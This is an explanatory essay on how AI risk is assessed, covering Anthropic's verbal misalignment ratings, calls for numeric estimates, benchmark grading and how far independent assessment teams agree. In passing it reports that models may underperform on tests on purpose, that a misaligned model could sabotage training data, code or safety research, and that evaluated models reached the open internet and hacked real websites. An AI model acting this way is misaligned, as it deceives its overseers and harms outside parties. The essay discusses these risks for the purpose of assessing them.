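| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
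| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The 2025 wording comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the closest thing to a definition, which is that the models did not pose a "significant risk" of autonomous actions that would contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe. An assessor who didn't know where "very low" ends would still have to decide what counts as a "significant" risk and what counts as contributing "significantly".

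Anthropic (2026) made the June correction because the summary of its system card disagreed with a later section of the same document. This was presumably a slip, but somebody would probably have noticed it before publication if the summary had given a risk of 1 in 100 and the later section 1 in 10,000.

The August verdict rests on several claims, most of which give likelihoods in words rather than numbers. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list one claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and another that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. US intelligence reports use "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%. A reader who takes the two phrases to mean 5% and 70% would put the chance that such misalignment exists and the company fails to prevent catastrophic harm from it at 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. Another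 reader who takes them to mean 20% and 55% would get 20% × 45%, or 9%. Both readings are reasonable, but the second gives a probability six times as high as the first, and neither accounts for how much harm the model would do.

The rating rose from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there's a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the assessor's best guess, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the best guess is wrong.

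Constantin (2026) describes such a mistake in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reporting that the company had to revise its February assessment of biological weapons risk after finding the gap in its filters. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, and the revised rating was still no higher than "low". Nobody outside the company can tell from that word alone how much the risk changed.

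Outside reviewers have sometimes accepted a risk rating but not the reasoning behind it. METR (2026) agreed that the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR (2026) went further on automated research, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. Mowshowitz calls the ratings "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions.

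### The demand for numbers

Collman and colleagues consider this vagueness a basic failure of risk management. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

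Their deeper objection is that the companies list risks instead of estimating the total. A list leaves out risks its writers didn't think of, and sometimes risks they knew about. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations was substantial. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a danger doesn't show that it is small.

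Collman and colleagues also argue that a good test score shows that a model can do something, but a poor score doesn't show that it can't. Someone may later draw out the ability with better instructions or further training, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. To show how easily companies forget this, they insert missing words into the companies' statements, adding "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that a safety standard "is appropriate" for its current models. They would like AI companies to follow NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

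Some of the essay depends on its authors' other views. They think building superintelligence now would most likely end in disaster, so they expect an honest estimate of the risk to be unacceptably high. They also suspect that companies avoid numbers because numbers would scare investors and lawmakers. They show that companies have this incentive, but not that it explains the omission. A reader who rejects both views can still ask why a company that rates a risk as "low" won't say how low.

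The companies' documents contain several answers to the essay, though they weren't written as replies to it. OpenAI said its 2023 framework covered only the catastrophic scenarios it "could reasonably envision", and Google DeepMind said its own covered the "main foreseeable paths". Read that way, neither company claimed to have measured the total risk. Collman and colleagues accept that this is the more defensible claim but think it is far too weak for a technology whose workings people understand so poorly.

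Anthropic responds that the field moves too fast to specify in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if only the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to admit when its own models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

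Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is not a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on the choices that developers and societies make. This is surely right, but a risk that depends on choices can still be estimated. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash, for example, even though it depends on the driver's choices. If better safeguards would change the probability of disaster, a developer could estimate it with and without them.

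### Estimating in powers of ten

One of the essay's authors, Joe Rogero, has also worked on a method for producing the missing numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a technique that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. In a nuclear plant, the analyst traces the sequences of events that could damage the core and works out the probability of each. Adapted to AI, the method goes roughly as follows:

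1. The assessor works through a list of the system's aspects, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it can act on, and looks for hazards in each.
2. For each hazard, the assessor traces paths to harm in society, both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. The assessor breaks each scenario into parts, places its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and writes down the evidence and assumptions.
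4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

The bands span orders of magnitude because there is too little history to estimate more precisely. In an invented scenario, criminals use a model to shut down a region's hospitals. An assessor might put the likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the severity between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The expected harm is then between 0.01 and 1 death a year, a hundredfold range, because each band covers a factor of ten.

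That is a wide range, but it's more useful than "low". If two assessors choose 2 and 4 on an ordinary risk matrix, they know only that one of them is more worried. With these bands, assessors who are two steps apart on likelihood differ by a factor of around a hundred, and they can check their written assumptions to find out why.

The analogy with nuclear power is weakest in how assessors get their numbers. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those rates because they know how the parts fit together. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts this way, and that the model may fail in ways its designers never considered. They advise leaving ample room for unknown risks. Assessors must again use their judgement to decide how much room is ample, and for catastrophes that have never happened, there is no record to use to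 correct an assessor whose estimates are consistently wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Grades against a reference

Another approach is to measure how a model responds when people ask for things it shouldn't provide, rather than trying to assess catastrophic risk. MLCommons, an association of companies and academics that produces benchmarks, has built a standard test for this. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, and bad advice on health or money.

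The tester sends the chatbot a large set of written prompts, some of them secret so that developers can't train for them. A group of specially trained language models classifies each answer by whether it breaks the rules for the hazard being tested, and people check a small share of these classifications. The chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on the share of its answers that break the rules.

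Most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference system made from openly available models. A chatbot is Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many bad answers as the reference, Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, Fair if it gives up to three times as many, and Poor if it gives more than that. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, requiring that under 0.1% of answers be bad.

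Suppose the reference fails on 2% of prompts and a chatbot fails on 2.8%. The ratio is 1.4, so the chatbot is graded Good. If MLCommons later replaced the reference with one that fails on 1%, the same chatbot would have a ratio of 2.8 and be graded Fair, even though its answers hadn't changed. A relative grade helps someone choose between products, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether a 2.8% failure rate is safe enough for its patients.

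The benchmark makes assessments comparable by fixing most of what a general-purpose model leaves open. It tests the model only as a chatbot for general information and conversation, one exchange at a time, so it misses dangers that build up over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues leave such conversations to later versions, list bias as a hazard they may add, and warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The interview tool's vendor could learn from an Excellent grade that the model very rarely produces hate speech when provoked, but not whether it marks applicants down for short answers.

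### Assessing the system in its setting

Some critics think assessment shouldn't start with testing models in isolation. They argue that harms happen to people in particular circumstances and usually need several things to go wrong together. For example, an interview tool might reject people with a particular accent even though its model might pass every test the developer could devise. These critics would start from the harm, work out which parts of the whole hiring process contribute to it, and bring in people who know about hiring as well as people who know about models.

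This works very well for the earlier stages of the interview tool example, where the employer can carry out an assessment in its own setting. It works less well for weapons, because a terrorist is unlikely to carry out an assessment, and by the time the setting is known it may be too late. The developer is often in the best position to act against such misuse, but the safeguards around a model matter as much as the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to approved organisations.

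The vendor and employer could sensibly assess hiring risks, and the developer most pandemic risks. But the vendor would still need information about the model that only its developer can measure or disclose, and developers have been reporting less of it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

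Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour may come from how the researchers selected sources, because they mostly limited outside papers to peer-reviewed work but didn't do the same for developers' reports. The selection less easily explains the gap in what outsiders can know, since only a developer can say authoritatively where its training data came from or what its moderators went through. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped to sell the product or comply with a rule.

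The study excluded both specialised safety tests, such as those on biological weapons, and evaluations of systems in particular uses. A developer could therefore do badly in it despite testing thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Those tests would be little help to the interview tool's vendor, who could find pages on whether the model can help make a pathogen but nothing on whether it scores dialect speakers fairly.

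### Before release, or before anyone uses it

A model is first used inside the company that builds it. Employees may use it for months before any customer does, and some models never reach customers. The August 2026 report covered one such model, which Anthropic called Model 2 and planned to keep for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An assessment done only before public release would have missed Model 2, even though it was the best model at the work Anthropic worries about most.

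Several of the dangers in that report could arise without any customers using the model. A misaligned model that helps to build its successor could tamper with the training data, hide a weakness in the code or covertly undermine the safety research. Anthropic's policy therefore covers some internal models, including any that carry out research autonomously on a large scale. But the company can publish its analysis after internal use has begun, up to 30 days after it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The August report also describes a review within the company before internal deployment.

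Recent incidents are a reason to check models earlier. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed its records. The harm came from testing, which is supposed to happen before anyone is exposed to risk. An assessor may therefore need to ask what a model could do during the assessment, and whether the test environment will contain it.

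METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A rule that required the same confidence before anyone used a model would require evidence that comes only from use. A staged approach seems more workable, in which a few employees first use the model with limited access and close monitoring, and the company widens access as evidence comes in. The company would still have to decide beforehand what result would stop the next stage.

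Outside review would also have to speed up. The August report described the models that existed on 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Reviewers' access has also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had extensive access to other private data for its review of the section on automated research.

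In a roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic said that rules on deploying dangerous models may need to be accompanied by rules on the pace of research, and it plans a framework for this by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). An assessor applying such rules might have to judge the risks of a model before anyone has trained it, with no known use to consider and no system to test.

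## Testing whether a second team would reach the same result

A regulator who reads one assessment of the interview tool can't tell how much of it depends on who wrote it. The three teams that scored the tool at 4, 15 and 10 are hypothetical, and the student in Johnson and Heidari's classroom who expected answers to vary from person to person was guessing. To find out, somebody has to ask several teams to assess the same system and compare their results.

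### How to run the test

1. The organiser gives every team the same version of the system, the same documents and test results, and the same form. If one team asks a question, every team gets the answer.
2. The teams work separately and don't see each other's results until all of them have finished.
3. The organiser compares the results of each step: the harms on each list, the causes, the ratings and the final decision.

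Comparing only the final decisions would miss differences in the teams' reasoning. Two teams could both score the interview tool at 12, one because it worries about wrongful rejections and the other because it worries about stolen videos.

The two teams' lists can be compared by counting the harms they share. If one team lists 12 harms, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the teams have named 16 different harms and share 37.5% of them. Deciding whether "humiliation" and "loss of dignity" are the same harm takes judgment, so it is sensible for two people to match the lists separately. Both teams should then rate the same list. Otherwise nobody can tell whether their totals differ because they found different harms or because they rated the same harms differently.

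### Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of matching ratings can be misleading, because even people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Many researchers use a measure that corrects for this, which Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the assessors agree perfectly, 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. By a common convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good and anything under 0.67 is too low to rely on.

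Suppose two teams decide whether each of ten harms from the interview tool is serious:

| Harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Team 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The teams disagree about two harms out of ten, so Dₒ is 0.2. Their 20 answers include 6 yeses and 14 noes. Dₑ is the chance that two of these answers drawn at random would differ, which is 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 / 0.442 = 0.55, although the teams agree on 80% of the harms.

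If each team had called only one harm serious, and they had chosen different ones, they would still agree on 80% of the harms, but Dₑ would drop to 0.189 and alpha to −0.06. The low alpha is fair, because the teams would not agree on any serious harm.

With a rating scale, alpha can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 2 and 3. The choice of weighting affects the result. In an example with four raters, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 by treating the points on the scale as unordered names, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as ordinary numbers.

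### Sorting systems under the AI Act

Legal classification should be one of the easier steps to repeat, since the assessor chooses from a few classes. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one, to sort eight systems into the draft AI Act's four risk classes. Four of the systems, such as a spam filter, were obvious cases. The other four came from writers who had found them difficult, and included speech transcription and a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going.

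Each person classified four systems from their own understanding of the Act, then the other four with the help of a kind of decision tree with 20 questions. Alpha changed as follows:

| Participants | Obvious cases, without tree | Obvious cases, with tree | Hard cases, without tree | Hard cases, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
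| Technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The decision tree seems to have helped people without legal training on the obvious cases, but agreement fell in both groups on the hard cases when they used it. This may be because the questions kept the Act's terminology, so participants had several chances to interpret an unclear term differently from one another. Hanif and colleagues suggest that the legal participants already had an intuitive sense of the right class, and that using the tree made them disagree more.

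These differences are small, and each figure in the top row rests on only 32 classifications, eight for each of four cases. Everyone used the tree second, so practice could account for some of the change. Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the cases may have mattered too. Perfect agreement on the hard cases may also be unrealistic, since the literature did not settle whether speech transcription was high-risk or minimal-risk.

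Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, came closer to the test described above. They used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of imaginary high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Six people with legal training, who had attended a session on the Act, rated the extracts. Three of them rated each extract from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act.

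Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one who tended to score about 0.9 points too low and another about 0.6 points too high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. An employer that hires a single assessor could get either the strict or the lenient one without knowing it.

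Differences in strictness don't explain all of the disagreement, though. One extract about risk management for a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two experts thought it very probably complied with Article 9, and the third thought it very probably didn't.

Automated questionnaires have not solved the problem. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 tools and tested the eight that use questionnaires on six imaginary systems, including one that screened CVs. They found several shortcomings, including inconsistent and irreproducible results. Some reports gave a plausible risk label without establishing which facts supported it, so a second assessor who got a different label would struggle to find out why. Tao and colleagues consider the tools useful only for early orientation.

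### Rating answers

Assessors might agree more if they shared a profession and used a detailed scale. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to messages that the researchers had written in the voice of people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, with a description for every point on the scales. They had spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

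Jafari and colleagues measured single-rater reliability, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or error. A common minimum is 0.40, but reliability for the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide, where a bad answer could do more damage, than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

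In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described judging the answers by different principles. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The difference was clearest on whether a chatbot had been open about its limits, where alpha was −0.20. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The first was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

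Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. They are probably right about the principles but too pessimistic about the scores. If the scale had limited answers without an explicit reminder to a maximum score of 2, the psychiatrists could have applied the rule consistently, even if one of them disagreed with it. Whoever wrote the scale would have decided the question of principle for them.

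The psychiatrists also barely distinguished the severity of harm from its likelihood. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that both reflected one overall impression. If so, an employer that multiplied the ratings in a risk matrix would be counting the same impression twice.

Explicit cues may help raters reach the same result, at least when the raters are machines. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three language models judge 1,200 answers to patients' questions for six kinds of risky wording. The scales had concrete anchors, such as 5 for telling a patient to stop taking insulin and 1 for suggesting a saline rinse.

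| Kind of wording | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that shouldn't be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert drugs | 0.19 |

Doshi attributes the pattern to wording. The top four categories have explicit verbal cues, such as "mg" or "call 911", while the bottom two require clinical judgement. But the category with the lowest agreement, high-alert drugs, has a published list of drugs, and the one above it has a list of approved hedging words, so a list evidently isn't enough to ensure agreement. The models had to distinguish answers that mentioned a listed drug as part of advice from those that mentioned it only as background, which is harder than spotting its name. High-alert drugs may also have come up rarely, which can lower alpha, as in the example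 where each team marked only one harm as serious.

The judges were three fairly small models, and Doshi had not yet compared their ratings with doctors'. Models trained on similar text may agree for reasons that have little to do with patients.

### Rating safeguards

Assessors can also rate a system's safeguards instead of its harms. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) tells the assessor which files to inspect for each safeguard and how to score it from 0 to 3. Two assessors separately scored 15 safeguards in each of two open-source AI projects. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and differed by more than one point in only one.

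Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement related to alpha, was 0.41 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.73 when large gaps counted much more than small ones. The method could look mediocre or good depending on which number a reader saw.

The two assessors differed most over scanning for security weaknesses. One gave the first project a 0 and the second a 2, while the other gave them a 2 and a 1, so they disagreed about which project was better. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where a document described a safeguard but no file showed that the project enforced it. An assessor of the interview tool would face the same problem if the vendor's manual stated that recruiters review narrow failures but the software did not require them to.

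Huang and colleagues expect one-point differences to have little effect on the final result. That may be optimistic, because seven of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score. Under their rules, if an essential defence against an attack scores 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility rating, whatever the other safeguards score. A one-point difference higher up the scale matters less.

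By contrast, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, reported very high agreement. Eight people applied a standard rubric to threats that the researchers had already identified. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity band, which matched the original band in 111 of 120 cases. This is good evidence that people can rate a given threat consistently, but it can't show whether they would have found the same threats.

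### From single ratings to whole assessments

In all these studies, the raters received the items to rate. The interview tool's assessor also has to find the harms, collect the evidence and combine the ratings, and a second assessor can differ at each stage. High agreement on single ratings is encouraging, but it doesn't show that two teams would make the same launch decision.

*AgentStripes* (2026) assigns AI agents an overall maturity level. In 22 pairs of repeated assessments, alpha for the individual ratings was 0.81, but the overall level matched in only 11 pairs. We should expect some mismatch if a level depends on several decisions. For example, if two teams have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent decisions, they have only about a 60% chance of agreeing on all ten.

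The result depended on the evidence as well as the judges. In those 22 pairs, both the file of evidence about the agent and the panel of judges had changed. In eight other repeats, where only the panel changed, the level matched every time. Eight repeats is a small sample, but it suggests running the test in two versions. In one, the teams would share a set of documents, to measure how much their judgement differs. In the other, each team would collect its own documents, so that the test measures variation in the whole procedure.

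Combining ratings can also hide disagreement. If every score from 8 to 14 leads to a review of the interview tool, two teams that score it at 8 and 12 will make the same decision. They would make different decisions if the employer raised the cut-off for review from 8 to 10.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The most thorough test of whole assessments comes from chemical engineering. In the EU-funded ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven expert teams from six European countries analysed the risks of the same plant for storing ammonia, a poisonous gas. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that 11 teams had produced very different results in an earlier exercise, from 1988 to 1990, but that the organisers couldn't trace the causes in enough detail.

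This time, the organisers tried hard to give everyone the same information. The teams received the plant's documents, visited it for two days and put questions to the staff. The teams met in workshops between the phases so that a misunderstanding in one phase wouldn't carry over. Each team analysed both the accidents it had identified and a common list of 11.

The main harm was also about as well defined as a harm can be. The teams estimated the chance that an accident would kill somebody who lived at a particular spot near the plant, and how many people could die at once. Even so, they differed greatly, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*:

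| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by an accident expected once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Reach of a deadly gas concentration if a pressurised tank bursts | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Average distance at which the yearly risk of death falls to one in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

To keep houses out of the deadly zone, a town planner would have to put them more than half a kilometre away according to one team and almost four kilometres away according to another. One team was much more cautious than the rest, but even without its estimate, the number of people affected would range from 20 to 200.

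The teams were better at finding hazards than at measuring them. The accidents they chose differed a lot in detail, but every team found the most important ones. Lauridsen and colleagues found that "catastrophic event" and "likely event" meant different things to different teams. For the catastrophic rupture of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole tank vanished and released all the ammonia at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the ammonia, and one assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof.

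The organisers then had the teams recalculate how often parts would fail, using the same pipe lengths and hours of use. For one pipe, the highest estimate had been 20,000 times the lowest, partly because the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. With a common length, the ratio fell to about 6. Most ratios fell to between 10 and 100.

Two gaps between the teams' estimates remained very large. For the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the highest estimate was 14,000 times the lowest, because one team had to guess how often a truck might move by accident or a worker might connect the arm badly. For a burst truck tank, the gap grew from about 150-fold to about 3,100-fold when one team's new estimate came out far above the others.

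The six teams that calculated probabilities mostly agreed on the ranking of accidents. Four of them considered a broken arm at the ship terminal the most probable accident, and Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six put a burst truck tank among the least probable. The seventh team, which counted how many separate things had to go wrong before an accident could happen, ranked a burst truck tank among the most probable accidents and a broken ship arm among the least. With only one such team, we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the method and how much from the people using it. But counting the barriers to an accident without considering how strong they are could easily cause such a reversal.

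The ammonia teams had agreed on a harm and had decades of data on pipes and valves, while assessors of hiring software have neither. But the interview tool's vendor can run a thousand recordings through the recogniser and count the mistakes, whereas nobody can run repeated trials to measure how often a tank bursts.

### Four causes of disagreement

Most of these disagreements come from definitions, facts, methods or values:

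| Cause | Example from the studies | Example for the interview tool |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a catastrophic rupture | Whether humiliation is a harm |
| Facts | How long a pipe is | How often the recogniser mishears an accent |
| Methods | Calculating probabilities or counting barriers | Taking the highest rating or the average |
| Values | Whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI | Whether losing one job is worse than losing control of a video |

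An organiser can find the cause of a gap between teams' scores by fixing one input and asking the teams to recalculate, as the ASSURANCE organisers did with the pipes. If both interview-tool teams use the same error rate and their scores converge, they had disagreed about a fact. If one team still rates a lost job 3 and the other rates it 4, the organiser can ask both to explain what the anchor means. If their explanations match but their ratings still differ, they probably disagree about values.

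Clear definitions and worked examples are the best remedy for the first cause. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise, ahead of the failure data and the gas models. Definitions can also reduce disagreement about facts by specifying what to measure, such as the error rate per applicant instead of per word. But somebody still has to measure it, so shared test results help more than a better-written form.

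Teams that use different methods need a common rule for calculating and combining results. They can discuss which rule to adopt, but an anchor for "severe" doesn't determine whether they should add ratings or multiply them. Anchors can lead teams with different values to give the same score, as a stricter scale could have done for the psychiatrists, without making them agree about what matters. A person who rejects the anchor may reasonably reject the score too.

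Discussion helps with all four causes to some extent, since teams can correct a misunderstanding or share a fact that only one of them knew. For example, *ROBoto2* (2025) describes two reviewers who judged the risk of bias in 20 clinical trials, one of them consistently more cautious than the other. After they met to discuss their differences, they agreed on every question.

Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the teams would agree on the next 20 trials. The two sets of ratings are no longer independent, and the more senior or stubborn reviewer may have won the argument. The psychiatrists had practised together too, and still disagreed when they worked alone. The organiser should therefore keep the original ratings and test the teams again on new cases.

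### Agreement is not accuracy

Two teams can agree because they overlooked the same harm. They can also agree because the questions on the assessment form are too easy. If assessors only had to check whether the interview tool had a privacy policy, they would all give the same answer without learning whether the videos were safe.

Accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions, because people agree more when they all make the same mistake than when only some of them make it. In Hanif and colleagues' experiment, participants with a legal background classified 71% of the obvious cases correctly without the tree and 79% with it, while their agreement, measured by alpha, fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The improvement in accuracy amounts to only one more correct answer out of 14.

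A team's own margin of error can also understate how far another team's result would differ. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's range of uncertainty was much narrower than the spread between teams' results. Each team had allowed for errors in its numbers but not for the possibility that another competent team would approach the problem differently.

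An employer can check some answers by observation, such as how often the recogniser mishears people. There is no such check for how bad it is to lose the chance of a job, so agreement between teams may be all that anyone can measure on that question.

### A record that a second team could repeat

A second team can repeat an assessment only if the first one wrote down what it looked at and which rules it followed. Huang and colleagues recommend that each report identify the exact version of the system, the scoring guide and the other rules behind the result. They also suggest recording the range of estimates when people disagree about how bad an outcome would be, and using the higher figure in official summaries.

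Here is a short record for the interview tool. It uses the invented figures and anchors from the earlier example, and covers one harm:

| Entry | Interview tool |
|---|---|
| System | Recogniser 2.1, scoring model 1.4, pass mark of 60 out of 100 |
| Use | First round of selection for about 10,000 qualified applicants a year; no recruiter reviews rejections |
| Evidence | A trial in which recruiters also assessed every applicant; human transcripts of 500 interviews |
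| Whose harms count | Applicants'; the employer's own costs go on a separate form |
| What counts as harm | Loss of a job opportunity, dignity, privacy or health |
| Harm | A qualified applicant loses the chance of one job |
| Cause | The recogniser mishears an answer, the model gives a low score, and the rule rejects the applicant |
| Likelihood per application | 4% for native speakers (rating 3); 10% for others (rating 4) |
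| Severity | 3, "loses the chance of one job"; one assessor argued for 4 |
| Rule | Multiply likelihood by severity and use the result for the worse-off group |
| Result | 12, review before launch; with a severity of 4, it would be 16, hold back |
| Not checked | Applicants who stammer; changes after the vendor's next update |

The second team should start with only the entries down to "What counts as harm" and make its own list of harms from the same evidence. It can then rate the first team's harm without seeing the first team's ratings. If it gives a likelihood of 2 where the first team gave 4, both teams can go back to the trial and check which applicants each had counted as qualified.
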